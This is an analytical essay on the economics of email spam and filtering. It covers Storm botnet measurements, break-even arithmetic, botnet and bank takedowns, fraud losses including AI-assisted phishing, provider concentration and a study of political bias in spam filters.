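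These results describe three campaigns by one botnet. CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the project's summary, warns that other products and tactics could have quite different conversion rates. The team also estimated that it saw only about 1.5% of Storm, a figure quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam*. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign would have sent around 900 million messages a day, less than 1% of the world's spam at the time.

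### Who still saw the spam

Kanich and colleagues left the inbox row of their table empty because they didn't know what filters the recipients had. But they used test accounts to measure how much of the spam reached the inbox at three large webmail services and behind one commercial filter, a Barracuda appliance that their department used with slightly lenient settings.

| Campaign | Gmail | Yahoo | Hotmail | Barracuda |
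|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 0.00683% | 0.00173% | None | 0.131% |
| Postcard | 0.00176% | 0.000542% | None | Not tested |
| April Fool | 0.00226% | None | None | 0.00826% |

About one message in 14,600 from the pharmacy campaign reached the inbox at Gmail, and about one in 760 did behind the Barracuda appliance. Hotmail refused most of Storm's messages during the connection, while Gmail accepted many of them and then put them in the junk folder. Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the filters based on one botnet's campaigns over a few weeks. The Barracuda results support the warning, since the appliance let through 16 times as large a share of the pharmacy spam as of the April Fool messages.

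The inbox rates and the list of targeted addresses can still be used to estimate how many of the website visits could have come from messages that reached inboxes at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail. About 3.2% of the addresses were at Gmail, so around 11 million pharmacy messages went there. At the rate in the test accounts, roughly 750 of them would have reached an inbox. The same calculation gives about 300 for Yahoo and none for Hotmail. Even if all 1,050 messages had each led to a visit, they would explain only a tenth of the 10,522 visits. For the postcard campaign, the limit is about 70 of the 3,827 visits, or less than 2%.

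So most of the visitors must have used other mail services, presumably ones with much weaker filters. A few people may have clicked on links in their junk folders, and the filters may have treated real users' accounts differently from the test accounts, but these effects would have to be very large to change the conclusion. In 2008 the spammers depended on people whose mail was poorly filtered, and the excellent filters at Gmail and Yahoo didn't protect those people.

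### An average for everyone's mail

To estimate what spam costs Americans, the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley needed the average share of spam that reaches the inbox across all mailboxes. Their paper, *The Economics of Spam* (2012), estimates the cost at almost $20 billion a year. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British campaign website, reports that they assumed 1.2% of the world's 90 billion daily spam messages reached an inbox, and that they called this an "educated guess". That would be about 1.08 billion messages a day.

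An earlier manuscript of the article has different numbers, and two of them appear to have a misplaced decimal point. It gives 1.8% in one place, based on 700,000 messages out of 382 million, which is 0.18%. It gives 3% in another place, based on one sale for every 8.3 million messages sent and one for every 25,000 that people saw. People therefore saw 25,000 of every 8.3 million messages, or 0.3%. Rao and Reiley also wrote in the manuscript that people would get 300 times as much spam if nobody filtered it, which fits 0.3% but not 3%.

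In the published version, as quoted in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), "300 times" was changed to "100 times", which corresponds to an inbox rate of around 1%. Rao and Reiley evidently raised their estimate before publication, so the 1.2% isn't just the old figure with its decimal point corrected. The article's catalogue entry mentions no later correction. Digitopoly puts the spam that gets past filters at 900,000 messages a day, but this must be a slip for about 900 million, because Rao and Reiley's estimate of the time people lose to spam requires around a billion.

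Stop Junk Mail also objected that, by its reconstruction, Rao and Reiley's sums treat all 1.08 billion messages as if they had gone to Americans, which would be 4.4 a day for each of 243.5 million internet users. This doesn't affect the inbox rate, but it means the estimate doesn't show how much spam an American found in the inbox.

The Storm data don't show which average is right. One in 400 of the pharmacy messages that reached an inbox led to a visit if 1.2% got through, one in 100 if 0.3% did, and about one in 60 if 0.18% did. All of these rates are believable for an advertisement. But not everyone can have been as well protected as Gmail's users, because then 44% of the messages that reached an inbox would have led to a visit, which is far too many for unsolicited Viagra advertisements.

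### What "more than 99.9%" leaves open

Google said in 2019 that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which implies that less than 0.1% reaches the inbox. This is consistent with the 2008 test, in which Gmail kept out 99.993% of Storm's pharmacy messages. The table shows what the various estimates would mean for a person who is sent 20 spam messages a day, or 7,300 a year.

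| Estimate | Inbox rate | Spam seen per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail test accounts, pharmacy spam, 2008 | 0.00683% | 0.5 |
| Google's claim for Gmail, 2019 | Under 0.1% | Under 7 |
| Barracuda appliance, pharmacy spam, 2008 | 0.131% | 10 |
| Rao and Reiley's manuscript, recalculated | 0.18% to 0.3% | 13 to 22 |
| Rao and Reiley's published article | 1.2% | 88 |
| Kaspersky's lower limit for filters, 2012 | Up to 2% | Up to 146 |

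Google's percentage is hard to check because the announcement doesn't define what it is a percentage of. The total might include every message that Gmail refuses during the connection, or only the messages it accepts and then examines. The more easily blocked messages Google counts, the higher the percentage. The percentage also depends on how Google identifies the spam it missed. If Google relies on users' reports, a fraudulent email that fools its recipient may never count as a miss.

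Kumaran says in the same announcement that the 100 million additional messages Gmail had begun to block each day came from the less than 0.1% of spam that used to slip through. If so, Gmail must have been receiving more than 100 billion spam messages a day, about the estimated total for the whole world in 2012. That is possible, since it works out to 67 a day for each of Gmail's 1.5 billion monthly users, the same figure AOL gave in 2003. But it suggests that Google was also counting refused connections, unless the 100 million and the 0.1% were calculated on different bases.

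Kumaran also writes that Gmail blocks the extra spam without blocking messages that matter to users, but he gives no false positive rate. The Storm study didn't measure one. To measure it, outsiders have to send a filter both spam and legitimate mail and report how it treats each, as was done in the small Teesside test of AI-written emails.

The false positive rate also matters more when spam is a smaller part of the mail. Cormack's typical laboratory filter misses 2% of spam and wrongly flags 0.2% of wanted mail. If 88% of incoming mail is spam, the junk folder will contain one wanted message for about every 3,600 spam messages, and hardly anyone will bother to look for it. If only 45% is spam, the same filter will put one wanted message in the folder for about every 400 spam messages.

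## Did filtering make spam unprofitable?

The profitability of spam also depends on how much of it reaches the inbox. Filters cut the income from ordinary spam so much that, on plausible figures, spammers would lose money if they mailed only people with good filters. But they didn't stop, because sending was so cheap and some recipients still had poor filters. Spam kept growing for years after good filters became common. It fell sharply between about 2010 and 2013, when companies were also attacking botnets and the accounts spammers used to get paid.

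### Graham's prediction

In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) predicted that spammers would give up if everyone had filters as good as his. He received 45 spam messages a day, and his filter let through about one a week. People can't respond to spam they don't see, so a filter that stops 95% of it should cut a spammer's revenue by a factor of 20, and one that stops 99.5% by a factor of 200. One spammer had told a Detroit newspaper that he charged $22,000 to mail his list of 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses by a factor of 100, that mailing would be worth $220, and Graham doubted that this would cover the spammer's costs.

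Graham also saw how the prediction could fail. Response rates could be as low as 15 per million, and spammers mailed the whole million to find those 15 people. If the 15 had bad filters, spammers would keep mailing everyone else too. He suspected these responders were also the least likely to train a filter, so he urged AOL and Microsoft to supply filters already trained on all their users' mail.

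Some providers reached his 95% within three years. *FTC Touts Anti-Spam Technologies* (Carlson, 2005) describes a test in which the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) posted 150 new email addresses on public websites. In five weeks, the 50 addresses at a provider without a filter received 8,885 spam messages. The other 100 were at two providers with filters, where they received 1,208 messages at one and 422 at the other. If each of those two providers had 50 addresses, their filters stopped about 86% and 95% of the spam. Yet spam's share of all email rose from roughly half in 2003 to nearly 90% in 2010.

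### The break-even condition

A spam campaign makes money if

inbox rate × conversion rate per inbox message × profit per sale > cost per message sent

Rao and Reiley's figures are $6 to send a million messages, one sale for every 25,000 messages that reach an inbox, and a profit of $50 per sale before the sending cost. If all million messages reached inboxes, they would produce 40 sales and bring in $2,000. The spammer needs only 0.3% of that to recover the $6, so the campaign breaks even when 0.3% of its messages reach an inbox.

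| Inbox rate | Income per million sent | Result after the $6 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | $2,000 | $1,994 profit |
| 5% (Graham's 95% filter) | $100 | $94 profit |
| 1.2% (Rao and Reiley's published estimate) | $24 | $18 profit |
| 0.3% | $6 | Breaks even |
| 0.1% (Google's upper limit for Gmail, 2019) | $2 | $4 loss |
| 0.00683% (Gmail test accounts, 2008) | $0.14 | $5.86 loss |

Graham was right that revenue would collapse, but a 95% filter leaves plenty of profit when sending costs this little. The Detroit spammer's price works out to $88 per million messages. At that price, an advertiser would need 4.4% of the messages to reach inboxes to break even, so a filter only slightly better than 95% would have made the mailing unprofitable. At $6 per million, the filter has to stop 99.7%. Botnets probably explain much of the difference in price, because they use other people's computers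 and internet connections.

The 0.3% is more an illustration than a measurement. With a profit of $50 per sale and a cost of $6 per million messages, a spammer breaks even at one sale per 8.3 million messages, which is exactly the sales rate in Rao and Reiley's manuscript. They seem to have worked backwards from the break-even point to at least one of their figures.

Storm's pharmacy campaign got one attempted purchase per 12.4 million messages. At the same profit per sale, it would have brought in about $4 per million messages. Anyone paying $6 per million to send them would have lost money, though operators with their own botnet might have sent them for less. The campaign's sales rate was nearly 200 times lower than Graham's 15 responses per million. Graham expected about the same drop from a filter that stops 99.5% of spam, but the match may well be a coincidence, since a response isn't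 always a purchase and the products differed.

### Why a few poor filters were enough

Protection can be very unequal even when the average inbox rate is low. Suppose 90% of people have a filter that lets through 0.01% of spam, and the other 10% have one that lets through 5%. The average inbox rate is then about 0.51%, and the campaign is profitable. About 98% of the messages that reach an inbox go to the poorly protected 10%.

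By this arithmetic, a careful spammer would drop the well-protected addresses, because a million messages to them cost $6 to send and bring in 20 cents. Storm's operators evidently didn't bother, and sent around 11 million pharmacy messages to Gmail addresses. Leaving those out would have saved them about $66. Graham's warning therefore held up well. Spammers kept targeting people with excellent filters because people with bad ones were still buying, and the providers with excellent filters still had to process the mail.

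Some recipients also want what spammers sell. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that there is "a non-trivial demand for the receipt of spam", and treat spam that doesn't deceive anyone as ordinary advertising. In a MAAWG survey, half of internet users said they had opened email they thought was spam, and 12% of those had done so because the product interested them. Someone looking for cheap Viagra may search the junk folder for it, a possibility Graham mentioned but thought uncommon.

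### Cheap for the sender, expensive for everyone else

Spam is unusually cheap compared with other advertising. In the 2000s, sending advertisements by post cost roughly $250 to $1,000 per thousand. The table shows how many sales each kind of mailing would need to break even at a profit of $50 per sale.

| Mailing | Cost per million | Sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements by post | $250,000 to $1,000,000 | One in 200 to one in 50 |
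| Jeff Slaton's email service, 1990s | $71 | One in 700,000 |
| Graham's Detroit spammer, 2002 | $88 | One in 570,000 |
| Spam at Rao and Reiley's cost | $6 | One in 8.3 million |

Postal advertisers got a response from about 2% of recipients on average, so they had to choose recipients and products with some care. A spammer can annoy eight million people for each customer and still cover the cost.

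Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs about $20 billion a year and brings in about $200 million for spammers and the merchants they advertise, or $1 of revenue for every $100 of cost. In their manuscript, they call this ratio three times as bad as the one for car theft and at least 100 times as bad as the one for pollution from cars.

According to Digitopoly, the $20 billion has two parts. About $14 billion is the value of the time people lose, at five seconds per message and $25 an hour. The other $6.5 billion is the cost of anti-spam technology, a rough guess about equal to Symantec's annual revenue. Joshua Gans, who wrote the article, asked around and found that people needed closer to one second per message. The inbox share is just as uncertain, since Rao and Reiley's manuscript implied a much lower figure than the 1.2% in their published article.

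| Assumptions | Lost time | Technology | Total | Cost per $1 of spam revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $14 billion | $6.5 billion | $20.5 billion | About $100 |
| One second per message | $2.8 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.3 billion | $47 |
| A tenth of the inbox share | $1.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $40 |
| Both changes | $0.3 billion | $6.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $34 |

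If only a tenth as much spam reaches the inbox, the total cost falls by more than 60%, and most of what remains is the cost of defending against spam. Spam is still very wasteful under any of these assumptions. Conversable Economist says American firms and consumers bear the $20 billion cost, but a passage New Statesman quotes from the article calls it a worldwide total. If it is worldwide, $25 an hour is too high a value for many people's time.

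Rao and Reiley also calculated that without filters the loss would exceed $1 trillion a year, though they warned against taking the figure literally, because people would stop using email before losses got that high. Gans concludes that $8 billion to $20 billion a year is the price of a mail system in which strangers can write to each other.

### Can filters increase the amount of spam?

Filters can also give spammers a reason to send more. In the model of Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto (2008), in *Spam*, one spammer faces one internet provider, whose filter blocks each message with probability q. The spammer can send several versions of an advertisement to the same person, and each has the same independent chance of getting through. With n versions, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − qⁿ, so the expected profit per person is

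(1 − qⁿ) × B − n × c

B is the average income from reaching one person, and c is the cost of sending one message. Once one copy has reached a person, further copies bring no extra income.

Suppose B is $1, a message costs 10 cents to send, and the filter blocks half of all messages. The first version brings in 50 cents on average. A second helps only if the filter blocked the first, so it adds 25 cents. A third adds 12.5 cents, and a fourth would add 6.25 cents, which is less than it costs. The spammer therefore sends three versions, and on average 1.5 arrive. Without a filter, the spammer would have sent one, so the filter has tripled the amount of spam sent and increased the amount in the inbox by half.

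A good enough filter reverses this. If a message costs 4% of what it is worth to reach someone, the spammer sends the most messages, about nine per person, when the filter blocks 90%, and gives up when it blocks more than about 96%. With Rao and Reiley's figures, a message costs only 0.3% of that value. The peak is then about 120 messages per person, when the filter blocks 99.2%, and the spammer gives up when it blocks more than 99.7%, the same break-even point as before. So whether Graham's prediction or Eaton and colleagues' warning applies depends on how good the filter is.

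The total volume also depends on how many people the spammer writes to. Better filters reduce the profit per person, so spammers have less reason to collect addresses that are hard to find. Eaton and colleagues therefore couldn't say in general whether a better filter would raise or lower the total, and they had no data on real spammers' costs and income.

The weakest part of the model is the assumption that each version has an independent chance of getting past the filter. If a filter blocks one version because of its link or the computer that sent it, it will probably block the others too. Each extra copy also gives the recipient another chance to report the campaign, but the filter in the model never learns from reports. Storm's pharmacy campaign sent the average address 1.6 copies, far fewer than 120. Spam grew rapidly while filters were spreading, which fits the model but would also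 fit a fall in the cost of sending. The volume figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Taking down Rustock

Defenders can also make spam less profitable by raising the cost of sending it. In March 2011 Microsoft and its partners, acting under court orders, cut the connection between the Rustock botnet's command servers and its infected computers. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) calls this the company's second high-profile operation of the kind, after one against the Waledac botnet.

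Global spam volume fell by 33.6% between 15 and 17 March, when Rustock was taken down, according to Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011). Rustock had been sending up to 13.8 billion messages a day. ITPro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* reports a separate IBM estimate of a 35% to 40% fall.

Other botnets soon took over some of the business, and one called Bagle became the most active. eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reports that spam fell from about 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion within a week, but by only about 2% over all of March. The monthly figure understates the effect because Rustock was still running for the first half of the month.

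Rustock didn't recover. By September, Microsoft counted 421,827 infected addresses, down from about 1.6 million. In January 2013, Krebs on Security, a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, used Symantec's data to show that spam volume had dropped from highs of 6 trillion messages a month to just under 1 trillion. The takedown can't explain all of that drop, because Krebs had already described a steep fall in January 2011, two months before the takedown.

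### Closing the shops' bank accounts

By this time most spammers who advertised goods worked on commission. An affiliate program ran the online shop, took card payments, shipped the goods and paid the spammer a share of each sale, typically 40% for medicines. The programs' margins were fairly thin. Savage (2013), a computer scientist who had also worked on the Storm study, puts a program's profit at 16.3% of revenue, after direct costs of 70.8% and indirect costs of 12.8%.

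Savage and others ran a project called Click Trajectories to find the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They bought goods from shops that spammers advertised and reported the results in 2011. Card payments for 76 orders went to only 13 banks, and three banks served the sellers of more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The three were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

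A spammer could replace a blocked domain within minutes, often for less than a dollar. Setting up a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers. The researchers suggested that American card issuers could refuse payments to the banks involved, and update their list of blocked banks faster than a shop could find a new bank. Virus Bulletin cautioned that closing three banks wouldn't end spam, as spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Blocking payments also wouldn't stop fraudsters who steal passwords, because they don't need an account for card payments.

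*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) could test the idea because Visa tightened its rules in 2011 and brand owners began to use them. Brand owners ordered counterfeit goods undercover, identified the bank that took the payment, and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. The researchers placed orders with 40 affiliate programs over two years to see what happened when a merchant account went out of use.

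| What happened next | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The program used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| It moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly caused programs to lose their banks, usually within 30 days, but were less successful at stopping sales altogether. For pharmacies, the share of accounts with no later successful purchase was lower after a complaint (4 of 32, or 13%) than without one (26 of 141, or 18%). For counterfeit software, the share was higher after a complaint (6 of 16, or 38%) than without one (8 of 44, or 18%). The complaint campaign against counterfeit software targeted every program and quickly reported each new account. One forum member wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", meaning the sellers of counterfeit software.

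Even switching banks could be expensive. Banks often held back 10% of a high-risk shop's revenue for three to six months, and a program that lost its account could lose that money too, sometimes more than $1 million.

The surviving shops defended themselves in ways that drove away customers. Some phoned buyers to confirm their orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence to keep out undercover buyers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were being completed. If sales fall to a tenth, the break-even inbox rate rises from 0.3% to 3%, so pressure on payments can make a mediocre filter good enough to make spam unprofitable. Some pharmacies also replaced brand names with generic ones so that brand owners had no trademark to complain about. Many disguised their card transactions as sales of groceries or cosmetics.

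Conversable Economist reports that Rao and Reiley favoured this kind of pressure on banks and also suggested a task force to "spam the spammers". Gans had once made a similar proposal to Yahoo and Google, suggesting that they answer each spam message with false details until fraudsters could no longer pick out their real victims. He learned that American law would treat this as an attack by the company.

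### Why senders still don't pay

Charging for each message would directly reduce the spammer's main advantage. By Rao and Reiley's figures, spam that reaches the inbox 5% of the time earns $94 per million messages after costs, so a charge of a hundredth of a cent per message would wipe out the profit. A person who sends 10,000 emails a year would pay a dollar. Better filters would reduce the necessary charge further, which is why Eaton and colleagues recommend using the two together.

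Another proposal was the attention bond, which would let recipients charge the sender a fee if a message wasted their time. Friends and senders of newsletters the recipient wanted would normally pay nothing.

According to Eaton and colleagues, nobody had put either idea into practice by 2008. Rao and Reiley were lukewarm about them, partly because no system connected sending email to payments. Spammers who send from hijacked computers would also leave the owners with the bill. If the fee went to the recipient, thieves would have a new reason to hijack accounts, since they could make each one send them thousands of messages and collect the fees.

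A charge also applies to wanted mail. Eaton and colleagues point out that it would stop some messages that are worth little to the sender but a lot to the reader, such as a stranger's helpful reply. Google's later rules for bulk senders avoid the billing problem because senders who annoy people lose access to inboxes instead of paying a fee.

### When one victim is worth thousands of sales

The break-even condition also shows why filters have more trouble with fraud. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports 24,768 complaints in 2025 about business email compromise, a payment fraud aimed at companies. Losses were almost $3.05 billion, according to CyberScoop, or about $123,000 per complaint. That is nearly 2,500 times the $50 profit on a sale of pills. With everything else equal, the break-even inbox rate would fall from 0.3% to about 0.00012%,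 or roughly one message in 800,000.

A convincing fraud takes more work per message, so everything else doesn't stay the same. The success rates and the $5 research cost in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the two effects compare. The cost of AI rewriting, 0.17 cents per email, comes from the SpamAssassin test.

| Campaign | Cost per message | Gain per success | Successes per inbox message | Break-even inbox rate |
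|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills | $0.000006 | $50 | One in 25,000 | 0.3% |
| Payment fraud, reworded by AI | $0.0017 | $123,000 | One in 25,000 | 0.035% |
| Payment fraud, $5 of research by hand | $5 | $123,000 | One in 25,000 | Over 100% |
| The same, but more convincing | $5 | $123,000 | One in 1,000 | 4% |

A fraudster who spends $5 on each message can't make money with a success rate of one in 25,000, even if every message arrives. Targeting pays only if it greatly improves the success rate or if the research becomes cheap. With AI rewriting, the fraud breaks even at an inbox rate of 0.035%, about a ninth of the rate that pill spam needs. These figures are optimistic for the fraudster because they count the victim's whole loss as income, although the fraudster has to pay helpers and loses some transfers to the banks. If the fraudster keeps only a tenth of the loss, the break-even rate rises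 to 0.35% and the advantage over pill spam disappears.

Personal details nearly tripled clicks in the 2026 field experiment with AI-written phishing. If payments rose in the same proportion, the break-even inbox rate would fall to a third of its previous level, though someone who clicks may still refuse to transfer money. The gain apparently came from the details rather than better writing, so AI may aid fraud mainly by cutting the cost of research from $5 to a few cents.

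### The latest losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses totaling $20.877 billion. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that losses rose 26% in one year and that fraud accounted for 85% of the total. These figures cover every kind of internet crime, including many that don't begin with an email.

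Phishing and spoofing, where the sender pretends to be someone else, led to the most complaints, at 191,561. But they don't appear in IC3's list of the ten costliest crimes, where the smallest total is $282 million, so the average loss per complaint must have been below about $1,500. Business email compromise made up 2.5% of complaints but nearly 15% of losses. The gap is partly due to classification, since the FBI may count a crime that began with a phishing email under another category.

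The FBI's report had a section on AI for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and losses of nearly $893 million. The security company SOCRadar notes that only a little over $30 million of this came from business email compromise, about 1% of that crime's total losses, and thinks the AI figures are probably too low. That seems right, because Hao and colleagues estimated that AI was writing 14% of such emails by April 2025, and victims usually have no way to know whether AI wrote an email.

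Fraud by text message has also grown. Americans lost $86 million to it in 2020 and $470 million in 2024, according to FTC figures cited in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026). Pritom and colleagues also found that the commercial tools for stopping such messages weren't robust enough, and that researchers had paid little attention to attacks that use language models.

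### Did filters push criminals into fraud?

Filters could increase fraud's share of spam even if no spammers switched from pills to fraud. If filters make pill campaigns unprofitable but leave payment fraud profitable, fraud will make up more of the remaining spam, even if there is no more of it than before. Some spammers probably did switch, and Kaspersky's 2012 findings suggest that some advertisers moved to Facebook.

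Neither effect explains well why losses are still growing so fast. Most mail services had good filters by 2012, but losses from text messages rose more than fivefold between 2020 and 2024, and the FBI's total rose by a quarter in 2025 alone. Email filters didn't change on that scale in those years. Other causes seem more important. Cryptocurrency, for instance, gave fraudsters a new way to collect money, and CU Times reports that complaints involving it accounted for $11.3 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of the total. Business email compromise also depends on companies arranging large transfers by email, and because it brings in $123,000 at a time, it would attract criminals whether or not anyone filtered spam advertisements.

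There is a stronger case that filtering pushed fraudsters to other channels. A fraudster who can't get a link past Gmail has an obvious reason to send it by text message, where Pritom and colleagues describe weaker defences. To measure this shift, researchers would have to follow the same criminals across both channels, or compare places where email filters improved at different times. The loss figures can't show it because they don't record what the thieves had tried before.

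## Who controls the filter, and what does it cost in lost mail?

Lost mail is one of the hardest harms of filtering to count. Fraud victims can report their losses to the FBI, but people don't know to report a job offer they never saw. Relying on a filter also gives power to whoever runs it, which for many people is now one of a few large companies. A long dispute over political email in the United States has tested what senders can do when they think such a company has treated them unfairly.

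### Better filters make lost mail harder to find

Graham thought that for most users, missing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam message. He also noticed that a filter's mistakes become more dangerous as the filter improves, because people stop checking what it has caught.

A more accurate filter can lose more mail than a less accurate one if its user stops checking the junk folder. Suppose an old filter puts 1% of wanted mail in the junk folder, and its user checks the folder often enough to rescue nine in ten of those messages. The user loses one wanted message in 1,000. A new filter puts only 0.2% of wanted mail there, but the user trusts it and never opens the folder. The user now loses one wanted message in 500, and probably thinks no wanted mail is being lost.

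Cormack's estimate for a good learning filter is also one in 500 wanted messages sent to the junk folder. At that rate, someone who gets 50 wanted messages a day would have about 36 a year sent there. Most of these would probably be newsletters or receipts.

*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a study by two university researchers, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, of WinRed, a platform that collects donations for Republican candidates. They looked at two periods in 2025 when WinRed's fundraising emails were going to junk folders. In the first, from February to April, only Outlook was affected, and first-time donations fell 83% below normal. In the second, from 30 June to 15 September, they fell 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Ellis and Powell estimate that campaigns missed 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million.

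That is about $823 per donation, which seems high for first-time donors, so the total may include later gifts from the same people. The estimate also measures what the campaigns lost, which can differ from what recipients lost. Recipients who had signed up missed mail they wanted, but those who had never signed up were spared some spam. The estimate is therefore better evidence of what reaching the inbox is worth to a sender than of what recipients lost. For comparison, the three main Republican party committees raised $377 million in 2025.

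### Why filtering favours large providers

The three largest webmail services went from 55% of the market in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012, according to Rao and Reiley's article on the cost of spam. Filtering gave large providers an advantage because much of its cost is fixed. A provider that spends $10 million a year on filter engineers pays one cent per mailbox if it has a billion mailboxes, and $1,000 per mailbox if it has 10,000.

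A small provider can avoid this expense by buying a filter or subscribing to a blocklist. A shortage of user reports is harder to make up for. If a spammer mails one address in a thousand at every provider, and one recipient in a hundred reports the message, a provider with a billion mailboxes gets 10,000 reports. A provider with 10,000 mailboxes receives ten copies and most likely gets no reports. The reports improve the large provider's filter, which attracts more users, whose reports improve it further.

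The Storm results suggest that many people who moved to the big services gained better protection. Filtering surely wasn't their only reason for moving, since those services also offered plenty of free storage.

Concentration does make each mistake harm the sender more. When many small servers ran different filters, a sender that one server blocked by mistake could still reach everybody else, whereas a sender that Gmail blocks loses all its Gmail readers at once. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, write that small and independent senders now face serious barriers to reaching the inbox, often without being able to find out why.

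### From open blocklists to private classifiers

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck argue that inboxes improved while people's organised ability to contest filtering decisions collapsed. They compare spam filters with ad blockers, recommender systems and automated financial advisers, all of which promised to act for their users. In their account, people can challenge such a tool collectively only if outsiders can observe enough to judge its decisions, have infrastructure outside the company's control to put their own judgements into practice, and have a formal way to challenge the rules.

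Early blocklists roughly met these conditions. Volunteers ran lists such as Spamhaus and SpamCop, and any mail server could use them. The listings relied on evidence that other mail administrators could also collect. The criteria were fairly transparent, and a listed sender could ask to be removed. People argued in public about who belonged on the lists. Some critics called it "digital redlining" when a list blocked a whole range of addresses, which could cut off an entire region or provider along with its spammers.

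From the mid-2000s, large providers relied more on classifiers that learned from their own customers' mail and gave senders no explanation when a message went to the junk folder. The industry agreed on its practices mainly in M3AAWG (formerly the Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group), which restricts membership and keeps its proceedings private. Gamba and colleagues call this change "depoliticization", meaning that a choice people used to argue about becomes a technical setting they can no longer challenge together.

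A simpler explanation is that companies had better classifiers. A company with reports from hundreds of millions of people could recognise botnet spam sooner than volunteers could. Gamba and colleagues accept that this may explain the change in spam filtering, but they think it leaves out the loss of people's ability to object. They concede that their cases don't show whether filters could have improved as much without that loss.

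Parts of Gamba and colleagues' own account support the simpler explanation. If recognising spam came to require data that only large providers had, outsiders would have lost the ability to check filtering decisions whatever anyone intended. Secrecy also helps filters work, because spammers test their messages against any rules they can read. Gamba and colleagues cite uBlock Origin as evidence that a filter can perform well without central control. This independent ad blocker relies on community-maintained lists and blocks far more advertising than the filter built into Google's Chrome browser. But spam filtering differs from ad blocking because only Google can see how Gmail's users responded to an email, while anyone who opens a web page can see its advertisements.

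Senders have no formal way to appeal, though a provider could offer one without revealing its classifier. It could tell a blocked sender whether the problem was a link, a blocklist or too many spam reports, and independent reviewers could check a sample of disputed cases.

"Collapsed" is also a little too strong. In 2011 Yahoo still used blocklists to refuse most of its incoming mail, and Google used at least one outside list until 2025. Google also publishes its main rules for bulk senders. Gamba and colleagues base their conclusion on a reading of the history and do not measure how often challenges succeeded before and after the change.

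### What three filters did with campaign mail

The best-known evidence of political bias in spam filters comes from the 2020 American election. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) created 102 email accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed each account up for mail from the two main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, with slightly more Democrats than Republicans. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November.

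In the 66 accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to the junk folder but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook junked 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo also junked a larger share of Democratic emails, by 14.2 percentage points. The imaginary account holders' age, sex and ethnicity made no difference.

Email from Democratic campaigns reached the inbox about 92% of the time at Gmail and 4% of the time at Outlook. Competitors' filters did not show whatever bias Gmail's filter had against Republican mail.

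The researchers used the other 36 accounts to test whether users could change the result. Opening all the emails had almost no effect, but moving them between folders had a large one at Gmail, as the table shows.

| What the Gmail user did | Democratic mail in junk | Republican mail in junk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Repeatedly moved all inbox mail to junk | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Repeatedly moved all junk mail to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

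A Gmail user who wanted Republican mail could therefore get nearly all of it after five rounds of corrections, but the same corrections hardly changed Outlook's filtering. WinRed's *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* disputes the Gmail result and claims that Gmail kept junking Republican candidates' emails even though the candidates' staff kept moving them out of the junk folder. Users have to open that folder to make corrections, and Iqbal and colleagues doubt that most undecided voters would bother.

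### Does the gap show political bias?

Republican and Democratic campaigns might have written different kinds of email, so Iqbal and colleagues tried to allow for this with propensity score matching.

1. For each email, use its measurable properties to estimate the probability that it came from a Republican.
2. Pair each Republican email with a Democratic one that has nearly the same probability, and drop the emails that have no close match.
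3. Compare how often the filter junked the emails in the two matched groups.

They did this first with ten properties of an email's form, such as length, links, images and capital letters, and then separately for each of six groups of topics. At Gmail, the gap between the parties stayed above 40 percentage points every time. They concluded that the sender's political affiliation appears to play some role.

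That conclusion goes further than the matching allows, because two emails with similar text can come from senders with very different records. The researchers' only information about a sender was its mail server's address, which they left out of the matching because most campaigns on both sides used large marketing companies. They couldn't match on how many people had reported a campaign's mail or whether the campaign had bought its address list. Gmail uses such reports, so the missing information may explain much or nearly all of the gap.

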